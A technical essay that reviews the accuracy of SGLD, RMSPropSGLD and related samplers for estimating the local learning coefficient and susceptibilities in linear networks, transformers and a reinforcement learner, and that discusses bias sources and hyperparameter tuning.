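Pepin Lehalleur and Rimányi proved the half-codimension rule only for the most degenerate weights, and in their 2024 paper they expect it to hold at every other optimum. The revision treats this local version as a theorem. Half the codimension is always an upper bound on λ, so if the rule failed at some optimum, the true λ there would be lower than the benchmark's value, which could not explain estimates above the benchmark.

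Hitchcock and Hoogland find λ by listing all the sheets through a point and solving one integer optimisation problem for each sheet. A five-layer network with Δ = 40 has 135,751 sheets, and a ten-layer network with Δ = 150 has about 10¹⁴. The number of problems, rather than the difficulty of each, limits the method to about 10,000 parameters.

The full list seems unnecessary, however, because only the smallest codimension matters. With equal widths, one can find it by minimising e₁² + … + e_N² once, subject to the limits on the runs. Even 40 layers give only 40 unknowns and 820 limits. If this is right, a benchmark could include generic parameters at every size.

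### Results for each sampler

| Sampler | Generic parameters | Special parameters |
|---|---|---|
| SGLD | accurate | too low |
| RMSPropSGLD, AdamSGLD | systematically too high, with little spread | about right or slightly high |
| SGHMC, SGNHT | accurate | similarly accurate on average |

All five samplers gave more scattered estimates at special parameters. The adaptive samplers showed no apparent overestimate there according to the revision's text, but a mild one according to its figure captions. SGHMC and SGNHT did best across special and non-special parameters.

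Raising SGLD's step size at special parameters did not help much and made more chains diverge. The quadratic calculation does not predict this. In that calculation, a larger step always raises the estimate until the chain becomes unstable, which happens only at step sizes far above the useful range. Real chains evidently leave the quadratic region at smaller step sizes.

These results also bear on two doubts about the published pseudocode, which computes the baseline on a single batch and halves the gradient in SGHMC and SGNHT. With the label noise of July 2025, the error in a single-batch baseline at width 40 would have a standard deviation of about 7,200, ten times the λ in the table, and would hide any pattern. So either the code computes the baseline on much more data, or the noise variance of the revision's labels is roughly a hundred times smaller. Halving the gradient would double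 the contribution of every quadratic direction that equilibrates. Both samplers are accurate at generic parameters, where such directions often contribute most of λ, so the code probably does not halve the gradient.

### A step size chosen with the answer in hand

For each sampler, Hitchcock and Hoogland used the step size with the best average accuracy. They tuned it separately for the two kinds of parameters and got the same value for both, except with SGHMC. This tuning requires the true λ, so the results show each sampler near its best. Someone with a trained language model can't tune this way and may do worse with any of the five samplers.

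One workaround is to tune on a model whose λ is known. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (2025) describes sweeping the sampler's settings on a linear network, keeping those whose LLC estimates matched the exact value, and then using them to measure how training examples influence the same network. RMSPropSGLD beat SGLD in that sweep, and its decay rate and stability constant hardly mattered within a certain range. But the sweep used all eight training examples at every step, so the gradients had no batch noise, and omitting the correction term Γ biases the estimates most in this setting. Choosing a step size that makes the estimate match the known λ can hide that bias, and the same step size may then be wrong at a minimum with a different mix of steep and flat directions.

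### Ranking and model size

The momentum samplers perform best in networks of up to about 10,000 parameters. RMSPropSGLD and AdamSGLD perform best in networks of a million parameters or more, but Hitchcock and Hoogland could compare the samplers there only at special parameters, because they could not calculate λ at generic ones. They say they can't tell whether the adaptive samplers would also perform best at generic parameters in large networks.

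These experiments differ in depth as well as size, with at most 5 layers in the small networks and up to 40 in the largest. The average rank of the target also depends on the kind of parameter. It is about d/4 for special parameters at any depth but about d/2^N for generic ones, so a five-layer generic network usually has a target of very low rank.

The missing test matters because special parameters are a thin subset of the optimal weights. Training would end exactly there only if something, such as weight decay, pushed every layer to the lowest possible rank. The ranking in large models is therefore based on a kind of minimum that training is less likely to reach.

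### Possible causes of the overestimate

Hitchcock and Hoogland have no explanation for the overestimate at generic parameters. The earlier calculations suggest three candidates, all of them conjectures.

As on the quadratic loss, batch noise inflates the contribution of steep directions to the estimate in proportion to the step size, and slow mixing shrinks the contribution of flatter ones. *The True Cost of Stochastic Gradient Langevin Dynamics* (2017) illustrates the first error on a Gaussian, where batch noise biased the average of a nonlinear function but not the estimated mean. The same bias can affect the average loss, since the loss is also nonlinear.

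The next table applies both errors to the two-layer network, using illustrative percentages rather than measured ones. With the small-step sampler, the quadratic directions contribute 10% too much and the flatter ones contribute 30% of the correct amount. With the large-step sampler, the quadratic directions contribute 25% too much and the flatter ones contribute 75% of the correct amount.

| Ranks of the two layers | True λ | Estimate with small steps | Estimate with large steps |
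|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 (special) | 687.5 | 486 | 691 |
| 20 and 20 | 687.5 | 686 | 816 |
| 40 and 10 | 800 | 880 | 1,000 |

With small steps, the errors resemble SGLD's, with estimates nearly right at the typical generic draw and much too low at the special parameters. With large steps, the errors resemble those of the adaptive samplers. One mechanism could produce both patterns if the adaptive samplers tolerate larger steps than SGLD can take without diverging.

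Separate tuning at generic parameters should have found a smaller step size that removes the overestimate, unless the step sizes tried were far apart. The example also has only two layers, and it isn't obvious that the overestimate would occur with five. In a typical five-layer generic network, quadratic directions account for only about 30% of λ because the target's rank is so low, although some of the other directions are less flat than at special parameters, with a loss that rises as a fourth power instead of a tenth.

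Without the correction term Γ, a chain whose preconditioner changes with its position samples too rarely near the minimum. *On the Convergence of Locally Adaptive and Scalable Diffusion-Based Sampling Methods* (Rensmeyer and Niggemann, 2024) tests RMSPropSGLD on a standard normal distribution with exact gradients and a decay rate of 0.9. After ten million small steps, the draws matched the predicted density, the normal density multiplied by about |w|^0.9. A direction sampled this way would contribute 0.95 to the LLC instead of 0.5.

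Label noise largely prevents this in the benchmark by keeping the running average v nearly constant. At the July 2025 noise level, the estimate for a quadratic direction would be about 1.4% too high. The baseline problem doesn't rule out a noise variance a hundred times smaller, which would make the estimate about 50% too high. On the other hand, omitting Γ causes a larger relative error where the loss is flatter, at least in one-weight models, so it should affect special parameters more than generic ones, but the experiment found the opposite.

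Each gradient is included in the average that divides it, which overcounts noisy quadratic directions by a fraction 1 − b, where b is the average's decay rate. Tuning the step size would not change this error. But at Adam's usual decay rate of 0.999 it is only about 0.1%, too small to explain why AdamSGLD also overestimates.

These candidates predict different responses to changes in the sampler:

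| Change to RMSPropSGLD | If gradient noise is the cause | If the omitted Γ is the cause | If the newest gradient is the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halve ε | overestimate roughly halves | stays | stays |
| Use larger batches, with ε adjusted to keep the actual steps equal | shrinks | grows | hardly changes |
| Freeze v early in the burn-in | stays | disappears | disappears |
| Restore Γ at full strength | stays | disappears | stays |

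Freezing the preconditioner is the easiest change to make. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (2020) already holds it fixed for many steps at a time, for example for one pass through the data. But Rensmeyer and Niggemann point out that, as the step size shrinks, updating it at intervals still approaches the same wrong distribution. The test should therefore stop all updates well before step 45,000, because the earlier distribution keeps affecting some directions for tens of thousands of steps.

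Restoring Γ takes more care, because Γ computed from the newest gradient alone is too small. Rensmeyer and Niggemann show that dividing it by 1 − b corrects this in the limit of small steps. Computing the second derivatives roughly doubles the time and memory per step, which is manageable at 12,500 weights.

### Comparing checkpoints

A bias that depends on degeneracy distorts comparisons between training checkpoints. These comparisons matter in studies such as *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026), which uses RMSProp-preconditioned SGLD to estimate the LLC of a reinforcement learner whose training passes through phases.

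Suppose a two-layer network moves during training from the first row of the last estimates table to the second. Its λ stays at 687.5, but the small-step estimate rises by 41% and the large-step estimate by 18%. A researcher could easily mistake either rise for a new stage of development. A real change can also look larger than it is. If the network moves from the third row to the first, λ falls by 14%, while the large-step estimate falls by 31%. Keeping the sampler's settings fixed, as *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* recommends, does not prevent this, because the weights still change.

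Cai reports an error in a real network that varies over training and reverses a trend. In all five training runs of a small image classifier, the variance-based estimate without noise correction fell between epochs 40 and 100. The corrected estimate dropped early and rose again late in 19 of 20 combinations of training run and localisation strength. That noise comes from the loss measurements, not the sampler's steps, so the case is only an analogy.

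Comparing the estimates for both checkpoints at two step sizes partly checks whether the sampler is producing the change. If the mix of steep and flat directions stays the same, the relative change in the estimate should be about equal at both step sizes. In the example with constant λ, it shrinks from 41% to 18%, which suggests that the sampler is producing some of the change.

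## Evidence from transformers and other networks where the true value is unknown

Nobody can calculate λ for a transformer, so experiments on transformers can't measure a sampler's error directly. They can show whether estimates agree across step sizes or chains, and whether estimates change when the network's behaviour changes. Hitchcock and Hoogland ran one controlled comparison of this kind. Later studies have used RMSPropSGLD in models of up to nine billion weights, and their settings show how researchers run the sampler when they can't tune it against a known λ.

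### One attention head at four step sizes

The comparison uses a small language model with four attention layers and no other layers. Each layer has eight attention heads, which move information between positions in a text. Hitchcock and Hoogland trained the model for 75,000 steps on the Pile, a large public collection of text. To estimate the LLC of a single head, they let the sampler change only that head's weights. Each head has about 33,000 weights, so its LLC can be at most about 16,400.

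They ran SGLD and RMSPropSGLD at step sizes of 0.0001, 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003 on checkpoints from throughout training. They sampled with devinterp, a public library for LLC estimation that Hoogland helped write. Computing each of the eight curves of LLC against training time took about 15 minutes on one TPUv4 chip.

The RMSPropSGLD curves agreed with one another over a wider range of step sizes than the SGLD curves, and the loss traces had far fewer spikes. When the step size was too large, RMSPropSGLD returned NaN, while SGLD could return a believable number with no warning. The true value is unknown, but those SGLD numbers disagree with one another, and if two step sizes give different curves for the same head, at least one curve is wrong.

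Agreement across step sizes ε is weaker evidence that an estimate is right than disagreement is that it is wrong. Batch noise, finite steps and slow mixing all depend on ε, so a curve that stays the same over a range of ε probably has little error from them. But the omitted correction term Γ and the localisation strength γ affect the estimate even when ε is tiny, so four RMSPropSGLD curves could coincide and share the same error from either source. The cap on RMSPropSGLD's gradient steps also suppresses spikes directly, so a smooth trace is partly due to the update rule.

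Running both samplers at the same ε makes them harder to compare, because their actual steps differ. In a language model the gradient of a single weight is nearly always far below 1, so unless the stability constant was close to 1, RMSPropSGLD divided ε by a small number and took longer steps than SGLD throughout. This makes its smoother traces more impressive, and it means that some of the disagreement among the SGLD curves may come from chains that moved too slowly at the smaller step sizes.

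SGLD fails differently here than in the linear networks, where it often ended in NaN. The loss function may explain the difference. A deep linear network's loss grows so steeply that an escaped chain soon overflows. A language model's cross-entropy loss grows only in proportion to the network's outputs, so an escaped chain can settle at a high but finite loss. RMSPropSGLD might still overflow because its steps get longer wherever gradients are small, including on a plateau far from the trained weights. This explanation is a guess that the experiment did not test.

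Hitchcock and Hoogland show results for only one of the 32 heads, the second in the third layer. Their description of the experiment omits nβ, γ, the number and length of the chains, and the stability constant. They probably used a much smaller nβ than in the benchmark, because at the benchmark's value of 72,400, SGLD would be unstable in any direction with curvature above about 0.55, even at the smallest of the four step sizes. They also left out the momentum samplers. The head has 33,000 weights, which puts it between the networks of up to about 10,000 weights, where those samplers did best, and the networks of a million or more, where the adaptive samplers did best.

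### LLC estimates from a reinforcement learner

*Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* applies LLC estimation to an agent that learns from rewards. The agent moves around a grid towards a piece of cheese, which lies in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and in a random cell in the rest. Its regret is the best achievable average reward minus its own.

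In the first of three training phases, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. In the second, it headed straight for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and in the third it went directly to the cheese. At each transition, the regret quickly fell and the LLC estimate quickly rose. This matches the paper's theory, which predicts that learning starts with simple, high-regret policies and moves to complex, low-regret ones.

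The agent's behaviour is a more demanding check than a smooth loss trace because it does not depend on the sampler. It supports the timing and direction of the changes in the LLC, but not their size.

The loss in this setting also falls outside standard LLC theory, because regret is not a negative log-likelihood. The paper replaces the likelihood with exp(−n × estimated regret) and proves that the LLC of the regret governs how the resulting distribution concentrates. To estimate the regret of weights w from recorded episodes, it multiplies each episode's shortfall in reward by the ratio of the episode's probability under w to its probability under the policy that generated it.

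If the sampler uses this objective, three things change for RMSPropSGLD.

- Regret lacks the link between gradient noise and curvature on which RMSPropSGLD's step sizes rely.
- The ratio is a product over all the steps of an episode. If w makes each of 50 actions 10% more likely, the episode's weight rises 117-fold. Gradient noise can therefore grow quickly as the chain leaves the trained weights.
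- Each episode's gradient is proportional to its shortfall in reward. For a nearly optimal policy almost every shortfall is close to zero, so the gradient noise almost vanishes.

The last change, omitting Γ, could mimic the predicted result. With very little gradient noise and a small stability constant, it can double a direction's contribution to the LLC estimate. This inflation would be greatest late in training, when the policy is close to optimal, so it would raise the estimate as regret falls. An abrupt rise would still mark an abrupt change in the agent, but some of the observed staircase's height could come from the sampler. Rerunning the estimates with a preconditioner frozen during burn-in would separate the sampler's effect from the change in the agent.

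### The same sampler, used for susceptibilities

Three other recent studies use RMSPropSGLD to sample near a network's trained weights and estimate susceptibilities. These are covariances that measure how two losses vary together across the sampled weights.

*Susceptibilities for Neural Networks Learning from Physical Data* samples two transformers. One, with 15 million weights, predicts which cells of a 16 × 16 grid are occupied, given that the occupied cells form a connected path from bottom to top (a percolating state). The other, with 433,000 weights, predicts the motion of 64 colliding particles.

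In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) study Pythia, a family of public language models. They measure how each attention head responds when a particular word in a particular context becomes slightly more common in the data. Grouping 780,000 such responses gave 510 clusters in the smallest model, including clusters for months, closing quotation marks and exponents in algebra.

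In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) work with the largest network, Google's language model Gemma 2 9B. They trained it to score answers by how much people would prefer them, and it learned to favour long and heavily formatted answers. They estimated how each of the 74,508 training examples affected this bias, reweighted the examples accordingly and retrained the model.

A covariance makes different demands on a sampler than the LLC does. On the quadratic loss, suppose one direction has variance v and the two losses have slopes g₁ and g₂ and curvatures b₁ and b₂ along it. The direction then adds

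g₁g₂v + ½b₁b₂v²

to their covariance. If batch noise makes v 20% too large, the direction counts between 20% and 44% too much, whereas its contribution to the LLC would be 20% too high.

Estimating covariances also takes more draws than estimating the LLC. One equilibrium draw is nearly enough for the LLC of a large network, but with 400 independent draws a correlation below about 0.05 is hard to distinguish from zero. However, these studies need only relative values. Gordon and colleagues rescale every head's responses to the same variance before clustering, and Wang and colleagues tune the overall strength of their reweighting by experiment. An error that multiplied all the susceptibilities by the same factor would not affect either result, though it would make an LLC estimate wrong.

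The table gives the settings of these studies, with the linear-network benchmark in the first row for comparison. All use RMSPropSGLD. A dash means that the study does not list the value.

| Model | Step size ε | Decay rate | Stability constant | nβ | γ | Batch size | Chains | Steps per chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear networks | varied | – | – | 72,400 | 1 | 500 | 1 | 50,000 |
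| Percolation, 15M weights | 10⁻⁷ | 0.99 | 0.001 | 50 | 0.5 | 256 | 12 | 10,240 |
| Particles, 433K weights | 10⁻⁶ | 0.99 | 0.001 | 1,385 | 1 | 128 | 16 | 2,000 |
| Pythia-14M | 10⁻⁵ | – | – | 3 | 300 | 16 | 4 | 5,500 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10⁻⁵ | – | – | 10 | 300 | 16 | 4 | 16,000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 10⁻⁷ | 0.99 | 0.1 | 300 | 50,000 | 16 | 4 | 3,000 |

Adaptive samplers still need tuning. The step sizes differ by a factor of 100 and the localisation strengths by a factor of 100,000. Even the two physical-data models, which the same researchers tuned with the same procedure, differ tenfold in ε and 28-fold in nβ.

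### How much the data shape the draws

Every study uses an nβ far below the value the theory suggests. With 74,508 examples and β = 1/log n, nβ would be about 6,600, or 22 times the value in the Gemma study.

Lowering nβ makes sampling easier. When gradient noise matches curvature, the error from batch noise is nβ/(4m) times εh, where m is the batch size, ε the step size and h the stiffness. The factor nβ/(4m) is about 36 in the linear-network benchmark, 4.7 for Gemma and 0.05 for Pythia-14M and the percolation model. In the last two, batch noise causes less error than the finite step size, and the narrow window that limits SGLD in the benchmark becomes much wider.

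The drawback is that the data have less influence on the draws. The data mainly determine how far the weights spread in a direction only if its curvature exceeds γ/(nβ). Otherwise, the Gaussian pull mainly determines the spread.

| Model | Curvature at which data and localising pull are equal |
|---|---|
| Linear networks | 0.000014 |
| Particles | 0.0007 |
| Percolation | 0.01 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 30 |
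| Pythia-14M | 100 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 167 |

The threshold is about ten million times higher in the last row than in the first. In the Gemma study, the data mainly determine the draws only along directions with a curvature above 167, and a trained network probably has very few of these. Along every other direction, the draws are close to Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1/√50,000, or 0.0045 per weight. Ji and colleagues had the same problem with Pythia-1B.

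An LLC estimate at these settings would count only the few steepest directions, so it would give little information about degeneracy. Susceptibilities are less affected, because they can be informative even when the draws are Gaussian. If every direction has variance 1/γ, the main term of the covariance between two losses is the dot product of their gradients divided by γ. One can compute that product exactly without a sampler. Sampling then adds only the curvature term and the contribution of the few steep directions.

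The physical-data study gives some evidence of how close the susceptibility is to the dot product of two loss gradients. In the percolation model, the dot product had a similar structure to the susceptibility and put the data in the same order throughout training, but it was less clean because it changed sign twice while the model was learning to percolate. This model has a much lower threshold than Gemma, so its susceptibilities could differ more from gradient products than Gemma's could.

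### Whether the preconditioner was active

Where gradients are much smaller than the stability constant s, RMSPropSGLD becomes plain SGLD with a larger step size, ε/s, for every weight. This step size is 10⁻⁴ for the percolation model, 10⁻³ for the particle model and 10⁻⁶ for Gemma.

Which case applies depends on the typical gradient of a single weight. The physical-data study plots the norm of the gradient over training for the percolation model but gives no numerical values. A gradient of norm N over D weights has a root-mean-square size of N/√D per weight, so the typical gradient reaches s when the norm reaches s√D.

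| Model | Stability constant s | Gradient norm at which the typical weight reaches s |
|---|---|---|
| Particles | 0.001 | 0.66 |
| Percolation | 0.001 | 3.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.1 | about 9,500 |

For the percolation model, training clipped the gradient to a norm of 1. At that norm, a typical weight has a gradient of 0.00026, about a quarter of s, and its step is 79% of the largest possible step, so the preconditioner barely adapts it. In the particle model, the typical gradient is probably closer to s, so the preconditioner may have more effect.

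A batch gradient with a norm of 9,500 is implausible in a trained model like Gemma. At a norm of 100, the typical weight's gradient would be about a hundred times smaller than s, and the sampler would be very nearly SGLD with a step size of 10⁻⁶, assuming it moves all nine billion weights.

A few weights, though, can have gradients far above the typical size. In the percolation model, a weight with a gradient of 0.01 gets a step 11 times shorter than a weight with a gradient near zero. So with a large stability constant, RMSProp mainly shortens the steps of the steepest weights, which are the ones that limit SGLD's step size. This may explain why the sampler is more stable in practice even when it hardly adapts the step sizes of most weights. But RMSProp with a large constant does not speed up the flat directions relative to one another, which was the other reason for adapting.

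A large s also reduces the error from omitting Γ. With a small nβ, the chain moves farther from the minimum, so more of its gradient depends on its position. In the percolation settings, position would account for about 84% of v in a direction where gradient noise matches curvature, compared with less than 1% in the linear networks. If v tracked the position closely and s were negligible, omitting Γ would make the mean squared spread of the draws about 70% too large. When s is well above the gradient, the preconditioner hardly changes as the chain moves, so most of this error disappears.

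Wang and colleagues also define v̂, which the benchmark's pseudocode for RMSPropSGLD leaves undefined. They set it to v/(1 − b^(t+1)), where v starts at 1 and b is the decay rate. At b = 0.99 the first v̂ is about 99, so the first step size is about ε/10. As the starting value fades, the step size grows to 5ε after about 460 steps and eventually to ε/s = 10ε, which amounts to a hundredfold warm-up. With γ = 50,000, a completely flat direction reaches 90% of its final variance after about 300 of the chain's 3,000 steps.

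### Chains too short for slow directions

The percolation study discards the first 9,728 steps of each chain and records the loss at each of the remaining 512. It estimates the susceptibility within each of its 12 chains and averages the results. A chain barely moves along a slow direction in 512 steps, so that direction adds almost nothing to a covariance computed within one chain, even after a good burn-in.

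Even at the largest possible step of 10⁻⁴, the recorded part of a chain shows only about a quarter of the variance in a direction with curvature 0.8, and about 5% in a direction with curvature 0.1. A curvature of 0.01 from the data would already outweigh the localising pull, so many directions that the target distribution includes are nearly missing from the result. An LLC estimate does not lose them in this way because it averages the loss itself, which includes the contribution of a direction that spread during burn-in even if the chain no longer moves along it.

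Gordon et al. and Wang et al. avoid most of this problem by recording one draw every 30 to 200 steps. Their strong localisation also helps, because it makes the sampler's positions along flat directions decorrelate within at most a few hundred steps.

### Tuning without a true value

The physical-data study gives the fullest account of how to choose settings. When the sweep over ε, nβ and γ found no combination that gave healthy loss traces at all the selected checkpoints, the researchers ran longer chains or used larger batches. Once they had a candidate, they ran the estimate at every checkpoint and inspected the traces again. They tuned each model separately, much as Lau and colleagues had retuned plain SGLD for each size of linear network.

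None of the checks involves the quantity the researcher wants to measure, so nobody can use the procedure, even unintentionally, to pick the settings that give the result they prefer.

Choosing hyperparameters by convergence checks tends to favour a large γ and a small nβ. A chain that samples only the Gaussian around the trained weights passes all of these checks, because its loss trace climbs and levels off without spikes, successive draws soon become independent, and separate chains settle at the same level. To detect this, one can run the same chain with nβ set to zero, so that only the Gaussian term remains, and compare the average loss. If the two averages agree, the data had no effect on where the chain went.

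The physical-data study lists as a limitation that it did not systematically test how its results depend on the sampler's settings. It relies instead on predictions from the susceptibilities. These suggested that percolation would be easier to learn from grids with fewer occupied cells, and retraining on such grids did speed up learning. In the particle model, the susceptibility of the attention heads changed sign when the model learned to resolve collisions, while the susceptibility of the whole model stayed flat.

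Wang and colleagues also tested a prediction by retraining. On their benchmark's hard set, in which the worse answer has the more impressive style, the reweighted data raised accuracy from 42.4% to 56.6%, averaged over five runs. Accuracy on a second benchmark fell by 1.4 percentage points. Reweighting by answer length alone raised accuracy on the hard set by 30 points, but lowered it by 41 points on the easy set and by 9.4 points on the second benchmark. The susceptibilities therefore contain more than a preference for short answers.

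These successes show that the draws contain usable information, but they are weak evidence that the sampler reproduced the target distribution, because gradient products might have supported some of the same predictions. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the relationship between their draws and the intended distribution is "not under good theoretical control".

The evidence from the Pythia models is similar. Of the 510 clusters, 259 matched features that a different method, the sparse autoencoder, had found in a larger Pythia model. The clusters also stayed distinct when Gordon and colleagues recomputed the responses in models of up to 1.4 billion weights. Clustering the larger models from scratch gave fewer clusters, between 241 and 358, which Gordon and colleagues suggest may be partly because sampling is harder in more dimensions. They did not run longer chains for larger models, using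 20,000 steps for Pythia-70M and 16,000 for Pythia-1.4B.

Longer chains would probably add little computation. The Gemma susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 GPUs, but sampling probably accounted for little of that. The sampler processes 30 batches of 16 examples between draws, or 480 examples, and each draw then requires the loss on all 74,508. If a sampling step takes three times as much computation per example as evaluating the loss, the steps account for about 2% of the total. Taking four times as many steps between draws would add about 6%, and a sweep over ε, nβ and γ that recorded only loss traces would use a small fraction of the original computation.
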